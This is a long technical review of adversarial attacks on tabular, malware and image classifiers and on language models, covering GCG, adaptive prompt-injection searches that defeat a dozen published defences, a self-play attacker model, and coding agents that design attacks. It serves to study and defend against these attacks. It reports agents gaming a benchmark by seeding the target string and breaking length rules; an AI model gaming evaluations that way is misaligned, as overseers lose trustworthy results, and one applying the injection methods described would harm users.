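CAPGD's predecessor, CPGD, also used penalties but reduced its step size on a fixed schedule. On one model for detecting phishing addresses, CPGD lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD lowered it to 10.9%.

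The evolutionary search, MOEVA, doesn't need gradients. It keeps a population of altered records, changes them at random over many generations, and selects those that come closest to being misclassified while obeying the rules. CAA runs CAPGD on every record and then runs MOEVA on those for which CAPGD found no adversarial example.

Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural-network designs on each of four datasets, with ε = 0.5 in ℓ2. They attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses and rejected loans, and counted any invalid record as a failed attack. Averaging their results over the five designs gives these figures:

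| Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAPGD time | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% | 3 s | 95 s | 44 s |
| Loans | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 3 s | 70 s | 37 s |
| Botnet traffic | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 6 s | 113 s | 128 s |
| Intensive-care patients | 76.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% | 3 s | 61 s | 45 s |

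On the 15 models outside the botnet dataset, CAA reduced robust accuracy further than either of its parts, CAPGD and MOEVA. The two attacks succeed on partly different records, so combining them helps even where their average results are almost equal. CAA improved most over MOEVA on a loan model, where robust accuracy was 24.1% under MOEVA and 2.4% under CAA. Most of that improvement came from CAPGD, which alone reduced robust accuracy to 2.6% in about a second.

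Simonetto and colleagues describe CAA as up to five times faster than MOEVA. It was that much faster on one loan model, taking 10 seconds to MOEVA's 50, but over all 20 models it took about three quarters of MOEVA's total time. On botnet traffic CAA was slower than MOEVA, because CAPGD found no adversarial examples and MOEVA then had to run on every record.

The botnet dataset has 360 rules, which may be why the gradient attack failed there. More gradient steps did not help, and a larger ε had little effect. Running MOEVA for more generations greatly reduced robust accuracy on some models. With the standard 100 generations, CAA left one network, RLN, with 94.0% robust accuracy. This fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000, so a tester who stopped at 100 would have wrongly called RLN robust. Two other designs stayed near 95% even with the longer search.

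Adversarial training protected some models more than others. It raised robust accuracy under CAA from 8.9% to 56.7% on one phishing model, but only from 2.4% to 10.4% on one loan model. It left another loan model unable to recognise any of the rejected loans, even without an attack.

### Rules during the search or after it

A simpler way to respect the rules is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid results. Zeng and colleagues tested this approach on a small neural network that predicts loan defaults, using CAPGD with ten steps and ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞. When they ignored the rules during the attack and filtered the results afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid records fooled the model. When they enforced the rules at each step and let the attack change only fields that a borrower controls, the average was 2,832.3.

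Filtering would make the model look almost perfectly robust. Changes to separate fields almost never satisfy an equation like the instalment formula by accident, so the filter discards nearly all attacks, including those that a small correction would have made valid.

On a dataset of online payments, enforcing the rules during the attack increased the number of valid successes, but restricting the attacker to the fields she controls reduced it. A tester who reports only the result with both constraints cannot tell whether the model or the attacker's lack of access blocked the attacks.

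These results come from neural networks, while many fraud teams use boosted decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Zeng and colleagues attacked the trees with Square Attack and found that filtering could change which type of model looked most robust. They did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, which would have been a stronger test of the trees. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) also found credit-card fraud models vulnerable to black-box and transfer attacks.

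Accuracy is also misleading on fraud data. In one dataset used by Zeng and colleagues, 0.17% of the card payments are fraudulent, so a model that approves every payment is 99.83% accurate. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how well the model finds the fraudulent cases.

### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Published success rates against malware detectors vary widely, even for the same attack, so a rate measured on one detector poorly predicts the rate on another. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier results, including an attack that misled MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, in 99% of cases. Another attack, based on reinforcement learning, evaded a detector made of decision trees in 68.64% of cases but MalConv in only 13.32%. A third evaded commercial antivirus products in 48.3% of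 cases.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that early attacks changed raw bytes and that adversarial training helps against several of them. Newer attacks target detectors that analyse a program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which its instructions can run. The same paper describes MalGuise as the most successful existing attack. MalGuise uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring long sequences of choices, to find changes that preserve the program's function.

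*PhantomCall* (2026) presents an attack on the graph of calls between a program's functions and compares it with MalGuise and an earlier attack, SRL. SRL changes only the graph and does not produce a program, so the researchers could not test it against MalConv, which needs actual bytes. SRL is what Pierazzi and colleagues call a feature-space attack, and its success rate is weak evidence of how often working malware would evade detection.

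Even attacks that produce a real file may break it. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tested a defended detector against attacks meant to preserve function. The attacks fooled the detector in 29.3% of cases, and 92.4% of the altered files passed checks on their structure. The paper gives an overall success rate of 24.9%, but this seems to multiply 29.3% by the pass rate twice, which gives about 25%. Multiplying once gives about 27%, which is probably the correct figure. The checks cover features such as the file's sections and its table of imported functions, and a file can pass them all and still crash when it runs.

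*PhantomCall* examines, as a research question of its own, whether altered malware still works. *Tarallo* (2025) goes beyond a structural check. It attacks detectors that watch a program's behaviour, so the researchers have to run each altered sample anyway. They run the original and the altered version several times each, because malware can behave differently from one run to the next. With only one run of each, a tester could mistake this variation for damage or miss real damage.

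*One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested detectors of malicious Python packages, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless packages, and also found that altered malicious packages could easily get past the best existing detectors. The false-alarm rate matters in such comparisons because a detector that flags almost everything is hard to evade but useless.

Some researchers try to remove the attacker's options instead of training detectors on adversarial examples. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proposes a detector that relies only on features attackers cannot change at will, however many changes they make. Some of the features it discards help to recognise ordinary malware, and the paper reports a trade-off between robustness and detection.

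### What real attackers do

Most of these attacks come from researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals generally use simpler methods. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. The group includes staff from Meta and two security companies, and Fabio Pierazzi, who led the work on Android malware.

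Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a commercial phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector flagged about 9,000 samples as uncertain and passed them to human experts. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small set of the others and found simple tricks that have been known for decades. The companion website for their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, has screenshots of 100 evasive pages from this study.

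In a 2021 contest, competitors had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more work time, which query counts don't measure.

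Systems with several layers, such as Facebook's spam filter, are another obstacle. Some of the filter's layers use no machine learning, and the upper ones block attacks that send many queries. The sender doesn't get an immediate answer and may not learn which layer stopped the message. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small share of malicious actions get through all the layers, and that these take great effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study a model alone when in practice it is part of a larger system.

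The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, gave an economic explanation. In his view, finding an adversarial example costs little compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern. Companies also face many ordinary attacks that already get through, so they have little reason to deal with adversarial examples first.

Research papers rarely consider such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 78 tested only deep learning, and just three reported any cost in money.

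Researchers have similar doubts about evading network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in traffic records. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that such evasion is still impractical. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see these models' gradients or easily query them, and that the features depend closely on each other. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed well-known "real-world" cases and found that many would not have served a real attacker's goals or were carried out by academics without malicious intent.

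The usual reply is that security tests should assume the worst case, since attackers may change their methods. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. Automation would also reduce the effort required. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that optimisation methods can produce adversarial examples on a large scale, and the Android attack already needed only minutes per app. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. This would probably take more attempts, but it would find some of the same weaknesses.

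The evidence that attackers avoid gradients is also weaker than it looks. The phishing study examined pages on which the detector was uncertain. An attack that stops just across the decision boundary would produce such pages, but one that keeps raising the loss, as PGD does, can make a model confidently wrong, and the study's experts would never have seen the resulting page. Incident databases are limited too, because a victim who sees only that malware got through cannot tell how its author designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

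The case studies give a security team good reason to deal with easy, familiar tricks first. They can't be used to estimate how many altered inputs a detector would miss, because a lack of recorded attacks can mean that the detector is strong or that nobody has needed to try. The worst-case argument justifies a strong search whenever someone claims that a detector is robust, but it isn't evidence that criminals will run one. It also applies only to changes an attacker could really make. Counting broken programs or impossible loans as successes overstates the danger, while filtering them out only at the end of the search can understate it by a factor of several hundred, as the loan-default test showed.

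## Language models as targets and as designers of attacks

Attackers can search for text that makes a language model misbehave, much as they search for images that fool a classifier. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in text that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Neither attack has a natural ε, so researchers usually limit the length and placement of the attacker's text.

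Language models can also carry out the search. Some write the attack text themselves, and others write new attack algorithms in code.

### Why text is harder to search than pixels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't move partway from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and each string differs from about 640,000 others in a single token.

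The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a white-box attacker can still compute a gradient. But the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large jump. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, and the attacker wants to lower a loss of (e − 1.5)². The current token has e = 0, where the loss is 2.25 and its slope is −3. There are two possible replacements:

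| Replacement | e | Change in loss predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Token B | 4 | −12 | +4 |

The gradient ranks B first, although B raises the loss. The loss is lowest at 1.5, but no token corresponds to that point. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable.

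### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known gradient attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It looks for a short string x that makes the model produce a chosen target text, by minimising this loss:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | context, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target, and the context is the rest of the model's input. The loss is the cross-entropy of the target. Each step has three parts:

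1. GCG computes the gradient at every position in the string and uses it to shortlist replacement tokens.
2. It builds 512 candidate strings from the shortlist, each with one token replaced, and runs the model on all of them.
3. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

The second part corrects errors like the one in the example because it measures the real loss of each candidate, but it also makes GCG slow. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG usually takes 500 steps for a string of only 20 tokens, which is 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations. AutoAttack needs at most 9,727 passes per image, about 26 times fewer, and image classifiers are usually much smaller than language models. The 512 candidates tested at each step are still less than 0.1% of a string's neighbours, so GCG depends heavily on the shortlist.

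Using a rough gradient still works much better than using none. *Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms designed by AI agents, compared 33 earlier methods, each with the same amount of computation, on making a model output a random sequence of tokens. Averaged over five models, GCG, which uses a rough gradient, reached a loss of 4.43, while the four methods that the study classes as gradient-free reached between 10.51 and 15.73. The comparison left out components that some of these methods use in real attacks, such as a second model that judges the answers, so it measures only how well they optimise this loss.

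As with image classifiers, the string with the lower loss does not always succeed. Suppose the target has two tokens and the model always outputs the most likely token. One string gives the target tokens probabilities of 40% and 99%, for a loss of 0.93. Another gives them 60% and 60%, for a loss of 1.02. The second string is certain to succeed, because no other token can have a probability above 40% at either position. The first string fails if another token has a probability above 40% at the first position.

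### Twelve defences against stronger searches

Papers on defences for language models often test them with a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences more thoroughly. All their attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, selecting the best attempts and updating the search. They used four versions of this cycle:

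- **Gradients.** They ran GCG against one of the defences.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Training then makes the more successful approaches more likely.
- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, so the search needs no gradients.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes, across 40 challenges.

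For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks:

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | over 95% each |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% each |
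| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | over 90% each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | bypassed in every case |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The results for the three trained defences resemble those for image networks trained on FGSM examples, which resisted FGSM but not PGD.

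The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether the model takes the same actions. The search defeated MELON in 76% of cases without any information about this check, and in 95% when the researchers described the defence to the model that rewrites the attacks. Most of the attack's success came from a more persistent search, and fitting the attack to the defence added 19 percentage points.

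These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different test sets for different defences. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and for the detectors they let the search see the detector's confidence score. Many real attackers would have neither the computing power nor access to the score. But the human competitors beat every challenge with only limited information about the systems they attacked.

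On a subset of the challenges, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and human participants in 100%. The opposite is true for images, where simple algorithms such as PGD break defences far more effectively than any person could by hand. However, a challenge counted towards the 100% if any participant broke it, so the comparison is between one algorithm and a large pool of attackers. It does not show that a typical participant did better than the search.

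Counting successes is also harder for text than for images. Anyone can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave that decision to another model. An attack that optimises this second model's score may produce answers that are wrongly scored as harmful, instead of making the target give harmful ones. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

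### Repeated and adaptive attempts in 2026

Later tests also found that fixed attacks miss many failures. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran automated adaptive attacks on ten defences, using five models, and reported that fixed tests often overstate how well a defence works. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, which tested AI agents in 21 scenarios, attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time with their first message and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they could adapt over 15 rounds.

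Pooling attackers helped there too, with three attacking models together finding up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. The defending models also had different weaknesses. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario the rate was 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals for those two scenario rates are wide (36–80% and 1–30%) but do not overlap.

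The number of attempts can matter more than the choice between two attacks. In a test reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every scenario had the same 3.1% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, as with restarts on images. On the same test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, which is below the single-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

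Adaptive attacks do not always find more adversarial examples. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, tried *AutoDojo*'s attack with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found little improvement over the original attacks. It limits this finding to that combination of attack and model, and excludes the results from its adaptive tests.

*APEX* also shows why a test of a defended agent needs to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes as well as how often attacks succeed. Under adaptive attack, a competing defence called StackOne blocked more of the agent's actions, which reduced the number of successful attacks but also the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

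### GPT-Red

Prompted attackers are limited by what a model has already learned about attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that it had trained specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other.

In a typical training exercise, the attacker may edit one piece of outside content that the defender will read, such as a search result or an email. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the final version achieves its assigned goal without breaking the scenario's rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

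Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker against several defenders because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses in individual models. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

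In a separate experiment, the researchers measured the benefit of revising drafts. They gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries, either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each response. Sequential attempts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. The tasks came from *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). A short program can check each task, for example by testing whether the defender revealed a secret number, so the attacker cannot succeed by fooling a judge.

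Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. For each scenario, they replaced the human-written attack with one written by a model. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it could not query the defender, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did best, clearly outperforming the humans. The researchers caution that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than human testers in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

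This result is consistent with the earlier contest, which people won. Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, while Nasr and colleagues checked whether anyone in a group of hundreds succeeded. A model can beat the average human attack and still miss weaknesses that one participant in a large group would find. The defending models and scenarios also differed.

GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals: lowering the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new product for sale at that price, and cancelling another customer's order.

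OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in a new automated test based on the 2025 contest. None of the human attacks saved from the contest worked on GPT-5.6. Both results are weak tests of the model, because the saved attacks cannot adapt to a new model and GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The 20.0% success rate within 15 attempts comes from a different test and is not directly comparable, but it shows that other attacks still work on a GPT-5.6 model.

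Guo and colleagues found a similar gap on a smaller model, GPT-5-Mini. Before extra training, it resisted an average of 84.1% of attacks across 16 tests, but only 63.8% when human testers adapted their attacks to it. After the training, the figures were 94.1% and 88.2%.

### Agents that attack published image defences

GPT-Red writes attacks, but a person designed the search around it. An AI agent that can write and run code could design the search too. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on published defences against adversarial images.

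A search of 612,495 research papers found 211 clearly different defences with public code. Most of the code would no longer run, even after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, which are much easier to read.

The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images. Using any method, it must return altered versions of the images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit (8/255 for colour images). An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its original value. This rule is easy to check, but an attack can succeed while missing many adversarial examples. The rule can also make success impossible. If a model is 90% accurate on ordinary images and 60% accurate under the strongest possible attack, no agent can bring it below the required 45%, so the best possible score on the test may be less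 than 100%.

Agents designed for other coding tasks broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues did better by dividing the work into four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences their best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed at each step:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
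| Carry out a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences because it could not get the code to work in the required form, so it never started on the adversarial examples. It failed on nine more because it could not replace a non-differentiable step, and on another nine because the gradient it obtained was useless. BPDA and similar techniques address these last two problems. An expert would recognise both problems, but the agent never found the right remedy when misleading gradients caused PGD to fail. Giving the agent the paper that described the defence did not help, and even giving it a published attack on the same defence made little difference.

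In July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported newer results in the conference version of the paper:

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equal on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can replace an expert should therefore try it on real code. The figures are more than a year old and probably understate what agents can do now, because newer models are much better at programming.

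In the first version of the study, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, a tester can afford to run an agent on every new defence, even if the agent usually fails.

### Claudini and the design of new algorithms

*Claudini* gave an agent a more open task than breaking a particular defence. The agent had to invent a better general algorithm than GCG and its successors. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in a loop in which it read the code and results of earlier methods, wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next one.

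The main task was to find a string of 15 tokens that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. These targets have no meaning, so an algorithm cannot succeed with tricks that suit a particular kind of request. The agent had access to all 33 earlier methods and ran 100 experiments on three models in turn, starting with Qwen-2.5-7B.

An agent that tries 100 variations might beat earlier methods simply by finding better settings. To test this, the researchers tuned each of the 25 best earlier methods for 100 trials with Optuna, a standard tool for automatic tuning. The best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The agent beat this by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version reached 0.12.

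The tenfold gain is for the targets that the agent used during development. On new targets, and averaged over five models, the improvement was smaller:

| Model | Best tuned method overall | Best earlier method on this model | Agent's 82nd version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.27 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in development) | 1.86 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
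| Llama-3-8B (not used in development) | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 2.51 | | 1.85 |

The agent's method tied with another of its versions for the lowest average, but an earlier method did better on two of the five models, although it had not been tuned on one of them, Gemma-2-2B. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because it worked on three models while Optuna tuned the earlier methods only on Qwen-2.5-7B. This advantage does not explain the result on Llama-2-7B, where the agent ran 44 of its experiments and still did worse.

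The improvements carried over to a different task. The researchers used the agent's algorithms to attack a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, trying to make it output a fixed, harmless word. The agent had never worked on that model, but its best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded on 82%. In a separate run, the agent designed attacks that succeeded against an open-weight safety filter more often than any earlier method.

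Most of the progress came from recombining known parts. The agent merged two published methods, added a variant of one of them, and then tried 46 versions that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as changing some tokens at random when the search stops improving. The agent's success depended on a library of attacks written by people. When the researchers gave it only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may be partly responsible, since the agent could test only complete attacks and not the smaller ideas that a researcher might try first.

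The agents also exploited weaknesses in the test. GPT-5.5, tried in the same loop, got a very low loss without a better algorithm by starting the search from a string that already contained the target. In the safety-filter run, Claude Opus 4.6 made its strings longer than the rules allowed and started new runs from the best string of earlier ones. These changes lowered the reported loss but did not help on new targets. Anyone who uses an agent to design attacks therefore needs to check its results on cases it has not seen, with a program it cannot change.

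### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their work on 13 defences that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A year later, a tool automated some of the work by assembling attacks from a fixed set of parts. AI agents can automate more of it, because they can read a defence's code and write parts outside that set.

The strongest evidence against the 2020 view comes from language models. The search against MELON used a description of the defence to change its approach, without a person designing the new attack, and GPT-Red learned to adapt to individual defenders by testing draft attacks on them. In both cases, though, the program received clear feedback after each attempt. Many of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied gave misleading feedback, and the hard part of attacking them was working out why.

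*AutoAdvExBench* tests that harder skill, and its results still gave the 2020 view some support in 2025. Agents broke at most 37% of the real defences, and misleading gradients were among the main reasons they failed. The agent in *Claudini* improved a general algorithm and did not have to diagnose a defence, so its success does not settle the question. It does show that an agent can outperform automatic tuning by combining published ideas, and much of Tramèr and colleagues' own work was choosing and combining known techniques. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore too strong, although agents have not yet been shown to replace experts on unfamiliar defences.

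*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least withstand attacks designed by an agent. This is a reasonable minimum, but a defence can survive such a test for reasons unrelated to robustness. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version, so most of them never reached the point of attacking the model.

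## How close an attack comes to the worst case

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, so testers want to know how far an attack falls short of the strongest possible one. They can estimate this for networks of any size by comparing the attack with the best results of many other attacks. On small networks, researchers can also compute the true worst case.

### Scoring an attack against a pool

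In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues record the smallest successful change that any attack in their pool found for each input. These values form the attack frontier, which has a robustness curve of its own. An attack's optimality score compares its curve with that of the frontier:

score = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero, and ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier's curve over the same range. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every input scores 1.

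Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find these smallest changes, in units of 1/255:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Here ε₀ is 6. The area under a curve equals the average smallest change, with any change above ε₀ counted as ε₀. This area is 3.25 for the frontier, 3.5 for attack A and 4.25 for attack B. Attack A therefore scores (6 − 3.5)/(6 − 3.25) = 91%, and attack B scores 64%.

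The score is sensitive to images that are very hard to break. If both attacks needed a change of 26 to break a fifth image, ε₀ would rise to 26 and the scores to 97% and 96%, although neither attack had improved. The ranking is therefore more informative than an attack's distance from 100%.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the original authors' code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. For fixed-ε attacks such as APGD, the benchmark split these passes among ten values of ε to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. It kept the best adversarial example from each run, even if the attack's code returned a worse one.

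These attacks had the highest average scores:

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, above 98% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

The choice of attack matters most in ℓ0, where σ-zero leads by 13 points on CIFAR-10. In ℓ∞ the top attacks have similar scores, and even BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point, scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10.

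Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use a linear projection of it, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Few use momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each feature. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this pattern does not prove that normalised gradients and shrinking steps caused the high scores, but it is consistent with the reasons for using them.

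### Different code for the same attack

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in ART, a widely used library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of starting APGD from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller values of ε. With more passes, the same code might do much better.

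On ImageNet, the original version of APGD scored only 39.1% in ℓ∞ and 36.2% in ℓ2, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97.0% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The choice of loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions had similar scores on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞.

Other problems were programming errors. The original code of the BB attack crashes unless every starting point is already misclassified, and the ℓ0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library can crash during its projection step. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one.

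A tester can catch some of these faults by running the attack with no limit on ε. Without that limit, Foolbox's version of BB still succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in ℓ2. Such faults can also make a new attack look like an advance when researchers compare it with a poor implementation of an old one.

### Whether one attack is best everywhere

An attack's score can vary widely between models. In *AttackBench*, PGD-ℓ0, a version of PGD that limits the number of changed pixels, scored 91% on one CIFAR-10 model and 43% on another.

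In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues looked for an attack that works best in every setting. They took known attacks apart and recombined the parts: four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start, and an optional change of variables that keeps features within their valid range. This gave 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known. They tested the attacks on seven datasets of images, phishing sites, network traffic and malware, using models with and without adversarial training.

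None of the 576 attacks was the strongest at every perturbation size. The ranking also depended on the dataset, the norm, whether the model had adversarial training, and how much weight the attacker gave to computing time.

On handwritten digits, the best-known attacks were not the best available. The researchers measured the perturbation, on a normalised scale, that each attack needed to bring accuracy below 1%:

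| Norm | Best attack | Best known attack | Rank of the known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 0.10 | 0.17 (JSMA) | 30th |
| ℓ2 | 0.12 | 0.24 (Carlini and Wagner) | 69th |
| ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.24 (APGD with DLR) | 17th |

In each norm, the best attack was a new combination of existing components, but its advantage was small in ℓ∞. The rankings apply to the researchers' own implementations of the attacks, and *AttackBench* has shown how much an attack's performance can depend on its implementation.

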